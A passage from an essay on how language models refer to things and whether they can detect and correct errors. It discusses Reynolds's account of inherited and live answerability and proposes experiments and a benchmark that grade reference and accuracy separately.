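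A model with separate records for separate tasks would do badly on the fourth test. On a causal theory, its code for an Atlantis city would still refer to the same city in every question, because Park used it for that city. But the model would lack a single internal state that could plausibly be its concept of the city, so the test is more useful for internal states than for words.

Before attributing a failure to the model, researchers also have to check, as in other steering experiments, that the intervention didn't just disrupt the model. They also have to check that it didn't change a copy of the depth information that only one task uses.

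### Reference without the means of correction

A model could do well on all these tests and still have no way to detect that it is wrong. Suppose a drought lowers a lake from 50 metres to 40 after a model's training ends. Without new information, the model will keep answering 50. That answer is now false because the model's word for the lake still refers to the lake, but the change in the lake can't affect the answer.

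In the August 2026 manuscript *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds argues that establishing what a system refers to doesn't establish that it can detect and repair new errors, an ability he calls corrective control. This ability belongs to what he calls an arrangement, meaning the model together with whatever records, tools, sensors and reviewers are available for a task. One of his examples is Izzy, the man in the sensory deprivation chamber, whose words may well refer although he can't check anything that never reaches his screen.

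Reynolds calls an output answerable to a fact if a mismatch between them can affect what the arrangement produces or accepts. This can happen in two ways. In derivative, or inherited, answerability, people corrected their claims against the facts in the past, and the effects of those corrections survive in the model's training. If surveyors once replaced a bad estimate of the lake's depth with a measurement, the model may give the right figure because of their work. In live answerability, a new mismatch can affect what the system produces now. For example, a sonar reading that reaches the model during the conversation could change the figure it gives.

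Training on text about the world isn't enough to give a model inherited answerability. Reynolds gives the example of propaganda, which its writers may have revised many times to persuade readers rather than to get the facts right. A model trained on it inherits the results of those revisions. Similarly, a model trained with an automatic arithmetic checker benefits from real corrections during training, but those corrections don't let it check new figures once the checker is gone.

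A live route isn't enough for corrective control either. Reynolds lists five things that have to work together on the same route, and the lake can illustrate them:

1. The change in depth has to reach the arrangement, for example through the sonar.
2. The arrangement has to be able to register that the reading and the answer disagree.
3. The reading has to be sufficiently independent of the answer, so it can't simply come from the same old record.
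4. The disagreement has to be specific enough to show what needs changing.
5. The arrangement has to be able to improve the answer in time.

In Reynolds's example, a separate monitor correctly detects that a thermometer has drifted, but the people who receive its alerts ignore them all. This meets the first four conditions but not the fifth. Even when a chatbot revises its answer after you correct it, the correction may last only until the conversation ends.

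Reynolds's main argument seems right, and it needs little more than one case in which a system cannot take in new facts but its concepts still refer to the same things. The argument matters for scoring because two systems can have the same tracking score and the same mean error today, although only one of them will detect the drought. To compare them, researchers would have to introduce new errors and record the share that each system corrects. They would also have to count the right answers that each system changes to wrong ones, since a system that changed every answer would correct some errors by accident.

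### Tests by route and task

Reynolds also claims, more ambitiously, that his account can predict which additions will help a system with which tasks. He proposes several ways to test this claim but hasn't yet run the tests on real systems. He uses supplementary simulations to check whether the analysis could recover a known difference, and he accepts that they can't show that the account is true of language models.

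The main design uses two kinds of medical question. Some depend on records, such as what a guideline recommends, and others depend on a particular patient's current condition. Researchers would give a model a search tool, a measurement tool, both or neither, and compare its accuracy on each kind. Searching should mainly help with questions about records, and measuring with questions about the patient. If searching improved accuracy on both kinds by 20 percentage points, that would count against Reynolds's distinction between the two routes, provided the tools had worked as intended.

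A success would support Reynolds's account only modestly because, as he acknowledges, anyone who thinks that models do better with relevant information would predict the same pattern. He therefore proposes a harder test, in which researchers would describe the routes in advance and then predict results for new combinations of tools and tasks. If a simpler model based on the information available predicted those results equally well, he could no longer claim that his account is useful for prediction.

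Another proposed test compares two checkers that review a model's answers. One comes from the same family of models and the other was trained separately, but they receive the same information and are equally accurate on their own. Suppose the original model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and each checker misjudges 100 of the 1,000. The related checker accepts 60 of the wrong answers, while the separately trained one accepts only 10.

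Each checker makes 100 mistakes in total, so the related one must also reject 40 right answers, and the independent one must reject 90. Whether the independent checker is better overall depends on how much harm those false alarms do. Reynolds therefore proposes to measure how often a checker repeats the model's errors and how often it rejects right answers, and to keep the two numbers separate.

In a third design, one system gets a fixed copy of a record and another gets live access to the same source. The experimenter then changes the source. Only the system with live access should change its later answers. This would show that the difference between inherited and live answerability has practical effects, but the result would again also fit a simpler explanation, that only one system has up-to-date information.

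### Grading an answer twice

Treutlein and colleagues come close to scoring reference and accuracy separately. They report the average error in the distances a model gives and, separately, how often it names the right city. But they trained the models on distances that were nearly correct, so they didn't test whether a model could identify a city while being badly wrong about it. The studies of invented citations and the real-or-fictional test don't show whether a model that cites a real paper has picked the one it was asked about. None of this work is a benchmark that grades the same answers for both reference and accuracy, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one.

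Such a benchmark could be as simple as 100 questions about people who share their names with someone else. Suppose one model picks the wrong person in 40 answers but says only true things about whomever it picks, while another always picks the right person but makes a false claim in 40 answers.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Answers about the right person | 60% | 100% |
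| True answers among those about the right person | 100% | 60% |

The first model needs a better way to tell people apart, while the second needs better information about them. To produce the lower two rows, graders would have to decide whom each answer is about before checking whether it is true. They could ask follow-up questions about the person's country, work or dates, as long as none of these is the fact in dispute. If the follow-up answers fit two people equally well, graders should leave the referent undecided. Choosing whichever person makes the original answer true would raise both scores without any evidence that the model was referring to the right person.
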